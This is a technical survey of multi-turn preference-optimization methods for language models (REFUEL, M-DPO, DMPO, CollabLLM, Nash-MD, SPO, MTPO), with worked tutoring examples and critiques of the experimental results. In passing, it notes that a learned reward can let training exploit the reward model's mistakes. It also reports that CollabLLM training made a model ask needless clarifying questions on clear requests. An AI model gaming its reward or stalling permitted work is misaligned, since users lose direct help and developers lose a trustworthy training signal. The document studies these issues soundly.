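Training on the model's own histories added 2.7 points to the average, and so did training on any turn instead of only the last. REFUEL does both and gained 5.1 points. The first row starts well and then declines, as we would expect from covariate shift. With 500 conversations, the standard error of each figure is about 2.2 points, so the averages are more informative than the individual turns.

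However, the methods also differed in how many long conversations they trained on. Of the dialogues with histories from the dataset, 54% had one turn and about 3% had five. When the model produced its own histories, each length from one to five turns made up about a fifth of the data. Some of the gain in later turns may come from training on more long conversations.

A second experiment mostly avoided this problem. It took the user's questions in a fixed order from existing dialogues, so all methods trained on the same mix of lengths. On the Anthropic dialogues, REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons with the original model, against 79.6% for REBEL trained on the last turn with histories from the dataset. On UltraInteract, the figures were 79.6% and 70.4%. But the questions no longer depended on the model's responses, so this was a weaker test of planning ahead.

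The paper claims that the 8B model trained with REFUEL outperforms Llama 3.1 70B in long conversations. It did so at turns 4 and 5, but the margins of 4.2 and 3.2 points may be noise, and the larger model was well ahead on average. Llama 3.1 8B, the next release of the model that REFUEL started from, came within about a point of REFUEL's average without the extra training. GPT-4, the judge, rated overall quality rather than mathematical correctness. In a conversation that Gao and colleagues use to show how concise REFUEL's responses are, the model wrongly converts 7 m 77 cm to 877 cm.

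These results date from 2024 and come from models that were small even then. More recent work, including Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiment with maths problems, supports using the model's own histories.

### Why DPO does not carry over directly

DPO can remove its constant Z(x) because both responses answer the same prompt. This also works at a later turn if both responses follow the same history. Two complete conversations share the opening prompt, but their histories differ from the second turn onwards, so their constants differ too.

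Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, work out what is left over. Let V(x_h) be the expected final result from history x_h under the best policy, less the KL penalties still to come. This is α log Z(x_h) under another name. Adding up the DPO equation over all the turns gives

final result = α Σ_h log [π(y_h | x_h) / μ(y_h | x_h)] + V(x_1) + Σ_{h<H} ( V(x_{h+1}) − E[V(x_{h+1})] ).

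V(x_1) is the same for both conversations, so it cancels. The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better or worse the user's replies turned out than expected.

Suppose two tutoring conversations open with the same question. In one, the student notices her mistake and later gets the new sum right. In the other, she is confused and gets it wrong. If we ignore the KL penalty, the expected result after the question is 0.75. It rises to 0.9 when the student notices her mistake and falls to 0.4 when she is confused, so luck contributes +0.15 to the first conversation and −0.35 to the second. The final results differ by 1, and half of that difference comes from the student's first reply, before we count any luck in the sum itself. A loss that omits the luck term attributes the whole difference to the tutor's responses.

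If the history fully determines each reply, there is no luck term. This is usually the case when a model writes code and an interpreter runs it. Xiong and colleagues can then use a multi-turn version of DPO, which they call M-DPO:

−log σ( α Σ_h log [π(y_h^w | x_h^w) / μ(y_h^w | x_h^w)] − α Σ_h log [π(y_h^l | x_h^l) / μ(y_h^l | x_h^l)] ),

where w marks the winning conversation and l the losing one. *SDPO* (2025), a paper on training agents for social interaction, attributes the same kind of sum to an earlier method for agents and notes that it came without a rigorous proof. The derivation by Xiong and colleagues justifies the sum for deterministic replies. For chats with people, they say, the loss is biased and doesn't lead to the best policy. Their suggested remedy is to train a value network to estimate the luck term, which would bring back the critic that DPO was meant to avoid.

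The M-DPO loss contains no terms for the user's or tool's replies. The policy doesn't control how they respond to a given history, so the probability of each reply is the same under π and μ and cancels in the ratio. If developers instead treat the whole transcript as one long response, the model also trains on predicting the tool's output, and a long error message from faulty code can have a large influence on the update.

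Xiong and colleagues tested the difference on maths problems, with a Python interpreter and up to six model turns. They sampled 30 solutions per problem, checked the final answers and paired a random correct solution with a random wrong one. They also discarded correct answers that the model gave after ignoring an error message, since it had probably memorised them. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school problems, and on the harder MATH set.

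| Base model | Test | Before preference training | DPO on the whole transcript | M-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | GSM8K | 77.5% | 81.7% | 83.9% |
| | MATH | 46.1% | 48.9% | 51.2% |
| CodeGemma 1.1 7B | GSM8K | 77.3% | 79.1% | 81.5% |
| | MATH | 46.4% | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 77.8% | 79.8% | 82.3% |
| | MATH | 42.7% | 45.1% | 47.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | GSM8K | 84.1% | 85.2% | 86.3% |
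| | MATH | 51.0% | 53.1% | 54.5% |

Leaving out the tool's output raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.5 points in all eight comparisons. The choice of reference policy mattered more for Gemma 1.1. The M-DPO runs in the table replaced the reference with the latest model after each round. When the researchers kept the original reference throughout, accuracy reached only 79.9% on GSM8K and 48.0% on MATH. Updating the reference limits how far the model can move in each round, but not over the whole of training. This suits tasks where a program can check the answer, but with a learned reward it leaves more room to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

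### Changing the penalty so that one constant remains

*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) changes the KL penalty instead. Ordinary DPO penalises the policy separately at each history, so each history has its own constant. The paper's method, DMPO, penalises changes in the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy reaches each combination of history and response, with later turns discounted by a factor γ. This measure is a single distribution over all combinations, so it has only one constant.

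Every turn adds a copy of that constant, so it still doesn't cancel when one conversation is longer than the other. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each conversation's total by its discounted length. The result is the M-DPO loss with a weight on each turn:

φ(h, H) = γ^(h−1) (1 − γ^(H−h+1)) / (1 − γ^H).

With five turns and γ = 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16, so the first response counts about six times as much as the last. As γ approaches 0, only the first response counts and the loss becomes ordinary DPO.

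The derivation has gaps. Shi and colleagues concede that the ideal occupancy measure may be impossible for any policy to produce. For example, the ideal might require 90% of students to notice their mistake, when the tutor's best question works on only 70%. They describe the loss as a good approximation. *SDPO* also argues that DMPO applies the Bradley-Terry model incorrectly and never justifies dividing by length. Dividing by length changes the assumption about the judge, whose preference now depends on an average over the turns instead of a total.

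DMPO's measured gains over DPO are small. In three simulated environments for tool-using agents, DMPO did better in eight of ten comparisons on noisy data, but never by more than 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. DPO won both comparisons on familiar household tasks, one of them by 0.041. The clearest evidence for dividing by length is a separate test in which DPO's performance fell quickly as the losing runs grew longer, while DMPO's held up better. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) applies DMPO to pairs of higher- and lower-scoring runs on command-line tasks.

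### Scoring a response by simulating what follows

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, return to comparing responses with a shared history. They score each candidate by simulating the rest of the conversation, with GPT-4o-mini as a user who has a goal in mind. The candidate's score is the expected value of

task result − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + interactivity,

where the task result measures how well the final answer or document meets the user's goal, the second term penalises conversations that take the user a lot of reading and writing, and a language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. The expected score is a Q-value, except that the simulation stops after a fixed number of further turns, w, to save computation. The researchers rank the candidates by this score and train on the ranking with DPO, or use the score as the reward in PPO. Since the candidates in each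 DPO pair answer the same history, the constant cancels as usual. DPO also needs no critic here, but the developers pay for simulated conversations for every candidate.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One response immediately supplies code, assuming that the user wants everything in lower case with common words removed. The other asks about such details first. A judge that rated only the immediate response scored the code higher. When the next two or three turns were simulated, the question scored much higher, because the simulated user's reply led to a correct function. In tests on document writing, rewarding responses based on simulated later turns also gave better results than rewarding the immediate response, even when the immediate reward covered the same qualities. Wu and colleagues found that simulating two turns was a good compromise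 between quality and computation.

The experiments compared a trained Llama 3.1 8B with the untrained model, which was tested both with and without a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated interactivity in the tests.

| Measure | Untrained | Untrained, prompted to ask | Trained with DPO on new simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
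| Code that passes its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity in document writing (out of 100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance, but the starting points were low. On 200 maths problems, the trained model solved 33 and the prompted model solved 25. Interactivity rose much more, which is less surprising because training rewarded it directly.

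The trained model also asked more questions when there was nothing to clarify. Wu and colleagues tested the coding-trained version on a separate set of ambiguous and unambiguous questions. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but answered only 72% of the unambiguous questions directly, down from 90%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the trained model makes the right choice more often only when more than about a third of the questions are ambiguous. Most users' requests are probably clearer than that, although an unnecessary question may do less harm than a wrong guess.

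CollabLLM is the only method here that was also tested with real users. Wu and colleagues recruited 201 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, story or personal statement over at least eight turns. Each person worked with the untrained, prompted or trained model without knowing which. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model, and people finished 10.4% faster than with the untrained model and 15.6% faster than with the prompted one. Of those who used the trained model, 56.9% rated their document very good, compared with 39.3% of those who used the untrained model. Ratings of the untrained model fell between turns 6 and 9, while those of the trained model kept rising.

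This is better evidence than a win rate against a simulated user, though only the participants judged their own documents. The prompted model's slower times suggest that training taught the model something about which questions to ask, not just to ask more. But the trained model hadn't fully learned to use the answers, since one participant complained of having to repeat information.

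## Nash equilibrium as the training goal

REFUEL, M-DPO and CollabLLM all rely on scores, which can't represent circular preferences. Several research groups therefore aim instead for a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

### Three tutoring styles

Suppose the automated tutor can run a whole conversation as a lecture, a quiz or a discussion. Judges who compare complete conversations prefer a lecture to a quiz 80% of the time, a quiz to a discussion 70% of the time, and a discussion to a lecture 60% of the time. No set of scores can fit these preferences, because lecture would have to score higher than quiz, quiz higher than discussion, and discussion higher than lecture.

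Developers can still fit a Bradley-Terry model to the data. If they compare each pair equally often, the best fit gives lecture a score of 0.41 and the other two styles 0. These scores imply that a lecture beats either alternative 60% of the time. That matches its average win rate, (80% + 40%) / 2, but a lecture actually beats discussion only 40% of the time. A policy that maximises the score always lectures, so it loses 60% of the time to a policy that always leads discussions.

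The winner also depends on which comparisons the developers collect.

| Comparisons collected | Bradley-Terry ranking |
|---|---|
| All three pairs, equally often | Lecture, then quiz and discussion tied |
| No comparisons of lecture with discussion | Lecture, quiz, discussion |
| No comparisons of lecture with quiz | Quiz, discussion, lecture |
| No comparisons of quiz with discussion | Discussion, lecture, quiz |

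Comparing one pair less often than the others can have the same effect as leaving it out. Quiz takes first place if fewer than a fifth of the comparisons are between lecture and quiz and the other two pairs share the rest equally. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, make the same point with another cycle, in which any of three responses can come first.

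Now take a tutor that picks a style at random at the start of each conversation, with probability 1/3 for lecture, 1/6 for quiz and 1/2 for discussion. Against this tutor, one that always lectures wins

1/3 × 50% + 1/6 × 80% + 1/2 × 40% = 50%

of the time. The same sum gives 50% for quiz and for discussion, so no style beats the mixture, and no other mixture does either. The weights come from how uneven the comparisons are. The result for lecture against quiz is 30 points away from an even split, so discussion, the style not involved, gets 30 parts. Lecture gets 20 parts from quiz against discussion, and quiz gets 10 from discussion against lecture.

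The equilibrium depends only on the three percentages, not on how often the developers compare each pair. The developers can estimate these percentages with a preference model, which takes two outputs and gives the probability that a judge prefers the first. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) point out that a reward model's score for a response depends on which responses it was compared with in the training data, whereas a preference model receives both responses and, with unlimited data, recovers the true probability for every pair in the data. With limited data, it can be wrong about rare pairs. If it estimated discussion's win rate against lecture at 48% instead of 60%, lecture would seem to beat both alternatives, and the computed equilibrium would be to lecture every time.

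### The game and its value

Let P(π ≻ π') be the chance that the judge prefers a conversation held by policy π to one held by policy π', when both start from the same opening prompt. The training goal is

max over π, min over π' of P(π ≻ π').

The inner part finds the opponent that does best against each policy π. The outer part then chooses the π that does best against its strongest opponent. This is a game between two copies of the model, each talking to its own user.

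The highest win rate a policy can guarantee is exactly one half. It can't guarantee more, because the opponent could copy it, and two identical policies each win half the time. By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, a player who may randomise does just as well choosing first as choosing second. A player who chooses second can win half the time by copying the opponent, so a player who chooses first must also have a policy that wins at least half the time against any opponent. An equilibrium therefore always exists, even when preferences are circular. Social choice theorists, who study how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, had long known the equilibrium policy as a maximal lottery. It is also called a von Neumann winner or minimax winner.

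Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show how to find a Nash equilibrium when a task takes several steps. They give each of two players an independent copy of the task. Each player sees only its own copy, and only the judge's final comparison links the two. This turns the search for an equilibrium into a problem that researchers already had tools for from their work on multi-player games.

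The simpler of the two reductions applies when the judge looks only at how each run ended, as when someone compares two kitchens after a robot has cleaned them. At the end of each pair of runs, the winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser 0. Each player then faces an ordinary task whose rewards keep changing because the opponent keeps changing. Algorithms for such tasks have a bound on their regret, which is how much more reward the best single policy would have earned over the same runs. If the regret after K runs is at most βK^(1−c), then K = (4β/ε)^(1/c) runs are enough to come within ε of the equilibrium. For common algorithms c is 1/2, so halving ε takes four times as many runs.

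When the judge may consider the whole trajectory, Wang and colleagues use an algorithm that keeps every model of the environment and the judge that still fits the data, and explores where their predictions differ. The data it needs also grows with 1/ε² for many kinds of task.

The two cases are similar for a language model, because the final history contains the whole conversation. But for tasks without special structure, the number of runs in the simpler reduction grows with the square of the number of possible situations. With only ten possible responses and ten possible replies at each turn, a five-turn conversation can end in 10 billion different ways. The reductions show that learning from circular preferences isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, but they aren't practical for training chat models.

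### Why one model can play itself

Training two models against each other takes twice the memory and is often unstable. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the second model is unnecessary if both players start with the same policy and learning algorithm. One player gains whatever the other loses in a comparison, so a response is equally good for either player. Both players therefore receive the same feedback in the first round and make the same update. Because they stay identical in this way throughout training, developers can keep one copy and let it compete with itself.

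The theorem covers any learning algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. The average of the policies from all T rounds is then within 2 × regret / T of the equilibrium. For conversations of H turns with |A| possible responses at each turn, one version of the algorithm comes within 8H√(log |A| / T) of the equilibrium, on a scale where a certain win counts as 1 and a certain loss as −1. With five turns and a thousand possible responses, reducing this bound to 0.1 would take about 1.1 million rounds. Swamy and colleagues also prove a faster rate, proportional to 1/T, when one policy clearly beats all the others.

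The guarantee applies to the average policy, not the last one. In the tutoring example, suppose the tutor starts with equal chances for all three styles. Lectures win 57% of comparisons and the other two styles win 47% each, so the tutor lectures more. As lectures become common, discussions increase because they beat lectures. Quizzes then increase because they beat discussions, and lectures increase again because they beat quizzes. The policy can cycle like this indefinitely while its average settles at 1/3 lectures, 1/6 quizzes and 1/2 discussions.

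In the algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), the policy produces several trajectories, a judge compares them, and each trajectory's reward is the share of the others that it beats. If the tutor holds eight conversations from the same opening prompt and one of them beats six of the other seven, that conversation gets a reward of 6/7. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO then trains the policy, with each trajectory's reward divided equally among its steps. This division doesn't change which policy is best, though it leaves credit assignment to the learning algorithm.

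This reward changes as the policy improves, unlike the output of a fixed reward model. A conversation that beats most of the tutor's early attempts may beat only half of its later ones. Comparing all eight conversations with each other also takes 28 judgements per prompt. In their robot experiments, Swamy and colleagues saved effort by comparing each new trajectory with a stored set of 10 to 100 recent ones. That works only because every run has the same task, so a model that answers many different prompts needs new comparisons for each prompt.

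### Tests on simulated robots

Swamy and colleagues compared SPO with a reward model that they kept updating on new comparisons during training, a stronger baseline than the usual reward model trained once. They did not test SPO on language models.

The first test was a choice among three options for three groups of judges, each with consistent preferences that became circular when combined. SPO found the equilibrium almost exactly for a range of group sizes, while training with the reward model typically produced a policy that always chose the same option. In the second test, a simulated four-legged robot moved around a plane. A run lost to any run that ended in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice the run that ended further from the centre won. The equilibrium is to spread the end points evenly around the circle. During training, the robot's end point moved round in full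 circles, so its policies matched the equilibrium on average, but each policy went to one particular place. The tutor that keeps changing its favourite style has the same problem.

The other tests had no cycles. When the judge picked the run with the higher true reward, SPO learned at least as fast as the reward model, although this setting should favour a reward model. When the researchers reversed some of the judgements at random, SPO matched the reward model in some environments and did noticeably worse in others, probably because a reward model averages out mistakes over many comparisons. SPO did better than the reward model when the robot had to maximise its total reward while keeping the reward from the last quarter of the run under a limit. The reward model in that test scored each step separately, so it couldn't express a rule about part of a run. A model that scored whole runs could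 have, so this result is evidence only against step-by-step scores.

### Nash-MD

Averaging all the policies from training is impractical for language models, because developers would have to store every version. Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose for single responses, makes the last policy converge. It first adds the usual penalty for straying from the reference policy μ to both sides of the game:

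P(π ≻ π') − α KL(π ‖ μ) + α KL(π' ‖ μ).

This game has exactly one equilibrium. For the three tutoring styles, with a reference policy that uses each equally often and α = 0.1, the equilibrium policy lectures about 44% of the time, leads a discussion 37% of the time and gives quizzes the rest of the time. A tutor that always lectures would beat it 52% of the time, but the penalty for departing from the reference policy would outweigh that advantage.

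In each round, Nash-MD builds an opponent by mixing the current policy with the reference policy,

π_t^μ(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηα) · μ(y)^(ηα),

and then makes responses that beat this opponent more likely:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t^μ(y) · exp( η P(y ≻ π_t^μ) ).

The "MD" stands for mirror descent, a family of updates that improve a policy in small steps by penalizing large changes. The pull towards μ damps the circling. (Multi-turn Preference Optimization, the self-play algorithm for conversations, uses a similar update with the current policy as the opponent.) Munos and colleagues prove that after T rounds the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8 / (α²(T + 1)). For the tutor with α = 0.1, the starting divergence is 0.05, and the bound doesn't fall below that until about round 16,000. Like the bounds for REFUEL and SPO, this bound is too loose to predict training time.

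A language model can't adjust the probability of every possible response, so the practical version samples one response from the policy and one from the opponent, and uses the preference model's comparison of the two as the reward. Munos and colleagues tried this on summaries of Reddit posts. They varied the share of the reference policy in the opponent from 0% (pure self-play) to 100% (always playing the starting model). PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, judged the summaries.

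| Share of the reference policy in the opponent | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against standard RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| 12.5% | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| 25% | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| 37.5% | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| 100% | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The most informative result is in the last row, where a model trained only to beat the starting model did so 94.3% of the time but lost badly to standard RLHF. A high win rate against one fixed opponent is therefore weak evidence of how a policy does against others. The smaller differences are harder to interpret because the researchers did not tune each method separately. The RLHF model also learned from a reward model while the others learned from a preference model, so the results depend partly on the quality of those two models. Munos and colleagues say the experiment was not meant to show that one approach is better.

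### How often preferences are circular

An equilibrium has an advantage over a score mainly when preferences are circular. Combining people's preferences can produce a cycle even if each person is consistent, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. Suppose judges rank three styles from best to worst. A third rank them lecture, quiz, discussion; a third rank them quiz, discussion, lecture; and a third rank them discussion, lecture, quiz. Two thirds then prefer lecture to quiz, two thirds prefer quiz to discussion, and two thirds prefer discussion to lecture.

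The percentages in the original tutoring example can't arise this way. A judge with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so the percentages for a group of such judges add up to at most 200. In the example they add up to 210, so at least one judge in ten must have circular preferences. Such a judge might compare a lecture with a quiz on clarity, but compare a discussion with a lecture on how much the student joins in.

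Psychologists have reported circular choices by individuals since at least 1969, when Amos Tversky published experiments on them. Munos and colleagues treat it as an open question whether individuals have circular preferences, but note that group preferences can be circular either way. Pásztor and colleagues cite reports of cycles in human feedback and in the verdicts of language models used as judges. Such reports establish that cycles occur, but not that they are common enough to matter in training.

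Counting cycles in a dataset doesn't show whether a judge's preferences are cyclic, because inconsistent answers also produce cycles by chance. Take three responses with Bradley-Terry scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0. If a judge compares each pair once, the three verdicts form a cycle about 22% of the time, even though the scores describe the judge's preferences perfectly. A reward model could therefore fit a dataset well even if a fifth of its triples form cycles. To distinguish cyclic preferences from chance, researchers need to repeat each comparison many times or show that cycles occur more often than the scores predict.

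Even a real cycle affects the equilibrium only if it involves the best responses. If one response beats every other response more than half the time, then without a KL penalty the equilibrium policy always gives that response, even if the weaker ones form a cycle.

### What an equilibrium does for a group of people

Social choice theorists argue for maximal lotteries partly because they have two consistency properties. If two groups of judges have the same equilibrium policy, merging the groups doesn't change it. If someone adds near-copies of an existing option, the copies share that option's probability, and the probabilities of the other options stay the same. Wang and colleagues cite a 2016 proof that no other rule has both properties.

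Language models often generate near-copies of the same response. Suppose the tutor has three versions of the discussion style that judges can't tell apart, along with lecture and quiz, and developers compare all pairs equally often. Quiz now has the highest Bradley-Terry score instead of lecture, because it beats discussions and there are more of them. The equilibrium still uses lecture 1/3 of the time, quiz 1/6, and the three discussions a combined 1/2. The KL penalty makes the equilibrium less resistant to copies, since adding them also changes the reference policy. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, mention a proof that a trained Nash policy approximates a maximal lottery.

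Some researchers make the broader claim that an equilibrium serves people with different tastes better than a score does. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of nearly equal size whose combined preferences form a cycle. A policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry score gives only one response, and a tiny change in group sizes can change which one. The equilibrium gives each of the three responses about a third of the time and shifts only slightly when the group sizes change.

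That argument depends on the cycle. With only two responses, if 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, the equilibrium without a penalty is to give A every time. If the figures are reversed, it is to give B every time. In an exact tie, every policy is an equilibrium, including one that always gives A. Swamy and colleagues nevertheless use a population split exactly in half to motivate their method, arguing that an equilibrium avoids leaving a large part of the population consistently unhappy. A standard RLHF policy can reflect a split more faithfully. With α = 1 and a reference policy that gives A and B equally often, it gives A 51% of the time when 51% of people prefer A. Developers who want responses in proportion to people's preferences would therefore have to specify that goal directly.

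### How strongly people care

A win counts the same whether the judge barely prefers one conversation or finds the other one harmful. This matters in conversations because the user's replies make the result uncertain. Suppose one way of teaching fractions always leads to a test mark of 70, while a more ambitious exercise leads to 75 for 60% of students and 20 for the rest. A judge who always picks the conversation with the higher mark prefers the ambitious exercise 60% of the time, so an equilibrium policy uses it every time, although it lowers the average mark from 70 to 53.

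Wang and colleagues show that comparisons may not contain enough information to determine which action has the higher average score. In one example, a judge always ranks three results in the same order. A risky action leads to the best or the worst result with equal probability, and a safe action always leads to the middle one. Scores of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit the comparisons perfectly and make the safe action better, but so do scores of 1, 0 and −0.5, which make the risky action better. More comparisons of this kind cannot establish which scores are right. Each action wins half the time, so the two are equally good under the equilibrium criterion.

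The Bradley-Terry model avoids this problem by assuming that stronger preferences show up as more consistent verdicts. If judges disagree about A and B but always choose A over C, the model gives C a much lower score. This may be wrong, since judges might all reject C over a trivial spelling mistake. A score accounts for rare disasters better than a win rate does only if it measures how bad they are, and for that developers would need ratings, observed consequences or some other information besides wins and losses.

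### A mixed policy and a single user

An equilibrium describes how a policy does on average across many comparisons, but each user has one conversation at a time. Under the tutoring equilibrium, a student who learns best from quizzes is quizzed in one sixth of conversations. The tutor picks its style at random, regardless of what the student needs, and picks at random again if the student starts a new conversation. It has to keep the same style throughout a conversation, because drawing a new one at every turn would be a different policy that judges have not evaluated.

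Pásztor and colleagues quantify this for the equal three-way cycle, in which the equilibrium gives each response a third of the time. A user has a 33% chance of getting their favourite response on the first attempt, 56% within two attempts and 70% within three. They also note that random variation is undesirable in applications where people need consistent answers.

### Letting one player move second

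Their alternative comes from Stackelberg games, in which one player moves before the other. A Leader gives a response, and a Follower sees it and tries to give a better one. The Leader chooses the response that wins most often against its strongest reply. Without KL penalties, neither player needs to randomise. In the tutoring example, lecture wins 40% of comparisons against its strongest reply, discussion wins 30% and quiz 20%, so the Leader lectures. The Follower answers a lecture with a discussion, a discussion with a quiz, and a quiz with a lecture. A student who keeps asking for something else therefore gets all three styles in three attempts, while three random draws from the Nash equilibrium would include a quiz only 42% of the time.

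Pásztor and colleagues trained one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to play both Leader and Follower. The Follower receives the Leader's response and an instruction to improve it. A preference model based on human ratings supplied the training signal and judged the results. The Leader's responses beat Nash-MD's 50.3% of the time, essentially a tie, and the Follower's beat Nash-MD's 59.4% of the time. A second attempt isn't enough by itself to produce this gain. When Nash-MD received the same instruction to improve its own responses, its new versions beat the old ones only 49.3% of the time.

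A larger test started from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had been through supervised fine-tuning. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares chat responses and corrects for length, the model's score rose from 8.8% to 35.0% as Leader and 44.6% as Follower. On IFEval, which tests whether responses follow checkable instructions, the starting model scored 67.5%, the Leader 71.7% and the Follower 61.9%. For many users, the Follower's higher chat score would not make up for following instructions less often.

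### Playing against several opponents

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, keep the equilibrium as the training goal but replace the single opponent with a group. Each policy is trained to beat all the others on average. If they share one judge, the average policy over T rounds approaches an equilibrium at a rate proportional to 1/√T. In practice the opponents are earlier versions of the same model, which should keep the policy from adapting too closely to the most recent one. The researchers also tried giving each player a different judge, to represent people with different standards. The players' objectives are then no longer exactly opposed, and the convergence guarantee no longer holds.

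Gemma 2 9B was trained for three rounds, and GPT-5-mini judged the results. INPO, shown in the table, is an earlier method based on a two-player Nash game.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 50.2% | 45.0% | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% | 6.87 |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% | 6.95 |
| Multiplayer, one judge | 57.3% | 52.3% | 7.03 |

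The multiplayer method did best on all three tests, by the widest margin on Arena-Hard. However, its training signal came from ArmoRM, the reward model that Gao and colleagues used for REFUEL. A reward model's preferences can't be circular, so the improvement can't have come from handling circular preferences. Playing against several earlier versions of the model may make training more stable.

### An equilibrium is only as good as its judge

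All these methods find an equilibrium for whatever supplies the comparisons, usually a model that imitates human judges imperfectly. Hosseini and colleagues work out how much this model's errors can worsen the result. Their method leaves the language model unchanged. It samples N responses to a prompt, has a preference model compare every pair, calculates the equilibrium among them and draws the final response from it. On the Reddit summaries, its win rate matched that of a fine-tuned model.

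In the theory, the damage grows with the preference model's typical error multiplied by a measure of how poorly the starting model covers the possible responses. If the error is one percentage point and the starting model gives its rarest response 10% of the time, people might still reject the resulting policy in up to 65% of comparisons with its best opponent. Guaranteeing this takes 212 sampled responses and more than 22,000 comparisons for a single prompt. Real language models have vast numbers of responses with tiny probabilities, so the guarantee gives no useful limit for them. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, apart from constant factors, no method that relies on the same starting model and judge can do better in the worst case.

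## Multi-turn Preference Optimization, the self-play algorithm for conversations

Nash-MD's last policy converges to an equilibrium, but only for single responses. SPO handles longer tasks, but its guarantee covers the average of all its policies rather than the last one. Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), which Lior Shani and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2024, extends Nash-MD's guarantee to conversations.

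### Two conversations and one comparison

As in the games described earlier, two copies of the policy hold separate conversations of H turns from the same opening prompt. A judge or preference model compares the two final states, x_{H+1} and x'_{H+1}, each of which contains a whole conversation, and gives the probability that the first is better. This is the only feedback. The theory assumes that the order of presentation doesn't matter, so if A has a 70% chance of beating B when A is presented first, it has the same chance when presented second.

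As in Nash-MD, each player pays a penalty for straying from the reference policy μ:

P_α(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − α KL_p(π ‖ μ) + α KL_p(π' ‖ μ).

The difference is that KL_p compares probabilities of whole conversations, including the user's replies, which no developer could calculate directly. Fortunately, a user who sees a given history responds in the same way whichever policy produced it. The probabilities of the replies therefore cancel, which leaves

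KL_p(π ‖ μ) = E_π [ Σ_h KL(π ‖ μ)[x_h] ],

where KL(π ‖ μ)[x_h] is the divergence between the two policies' responses at history x_h. Suppose the tutor's responses diverge from the reference by 0.2 at the opening and by 0.5 when a student is confused, which happens in 30% of conversations, and not at all elsewhere. The total is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35. As with Nash-MD, the penalty leaves the game with exactly one equilibrium.

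### Judging a response against conversations that start over

An ordinary Q-function gives the expected final score after a certain response. This game has no score, so Lang and colleagues use the chance of beating an opponent, and their Q-function depends on two policies:

Q_α^{π,π'}(x_h, y_h) = E_π [ P(x_{H+1} ≻ π') − α Σ_{h'=h}^{H} KL(π ‖ μ)[x_{h'}] | x_h, y_h ].

Here P(x_{H+1} ≻ π') is the probability that the finished conversation is preferred to one generated by π'. The policy π gives response y_h at history x_h and continues the conversation to the end. Its opponent π' starts from the opening prompt, so its conversation may never pass through x_h.

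Suppose the judge cares only whether the student gets the final sum right, and picks at random if both students succeed or both fail. The tutor opens with its question half the time and states the rule otherwise. The student succeeds in 75% of the conversations that open with the question and 55% of those that open with the rule, so an opponent with the same policy succeeds 65% of the time. A successful conversation beats this opponent with probability 0.35 + 0.65/2 = 67.5%, and a failed one with probability 0.35/2 = 17.5%. If the policy is still identical to the reference, so there is no penalty, the Q-values are as follows.

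| History | Response | Success rate | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Ask the question | 75% | 0.55 |
| Opening | State the rule | 55% | 0.45 |
| Student is confused | Draw two bars | 60% | 0.475 |
| Student is confused | Rephrase the question | 20% | 0.275 |

Both responses to the confused student have values below 0.5 because her conversation is going worse than the opponent's average conversation. If the opponent also had to start from her confused reply, the values would be 0.6 and 0.4, which are still 0.2 apart. For this judge, then, the opponent's starting point doesn't affect which response is better.

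It can when preferences are circular. Suppose the tutor opens either by explaining a worked example or by asking for the student's opinion. Asking for an opinion leads to a discussion. After the worked example, the tutor can continue with a lecture or switch to a quiz. As before, the judge prefers a lecture to a quiz 80% of the time, a quiz to a discussion 70%, and a discussion to a lecture 60%.

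If the judge compared only the two ways of continuing after the worked example, the lecture would win easily. But suppose the current policy gives lectures in 20% of conversations, quizzes in 20% and discussions in 60%. Against this policy, a lecture wins

0.2 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% + 0.6 × 40% = 50%

of the time, and a quiz wins

0.2 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.6 × 70% = 56%.

The tutor should therefore give more quizzes after the worked example, because most opposing conversations are discussions. Comparing only conversations that continue from the worked example would leave out these discussions, because none of them includes it.

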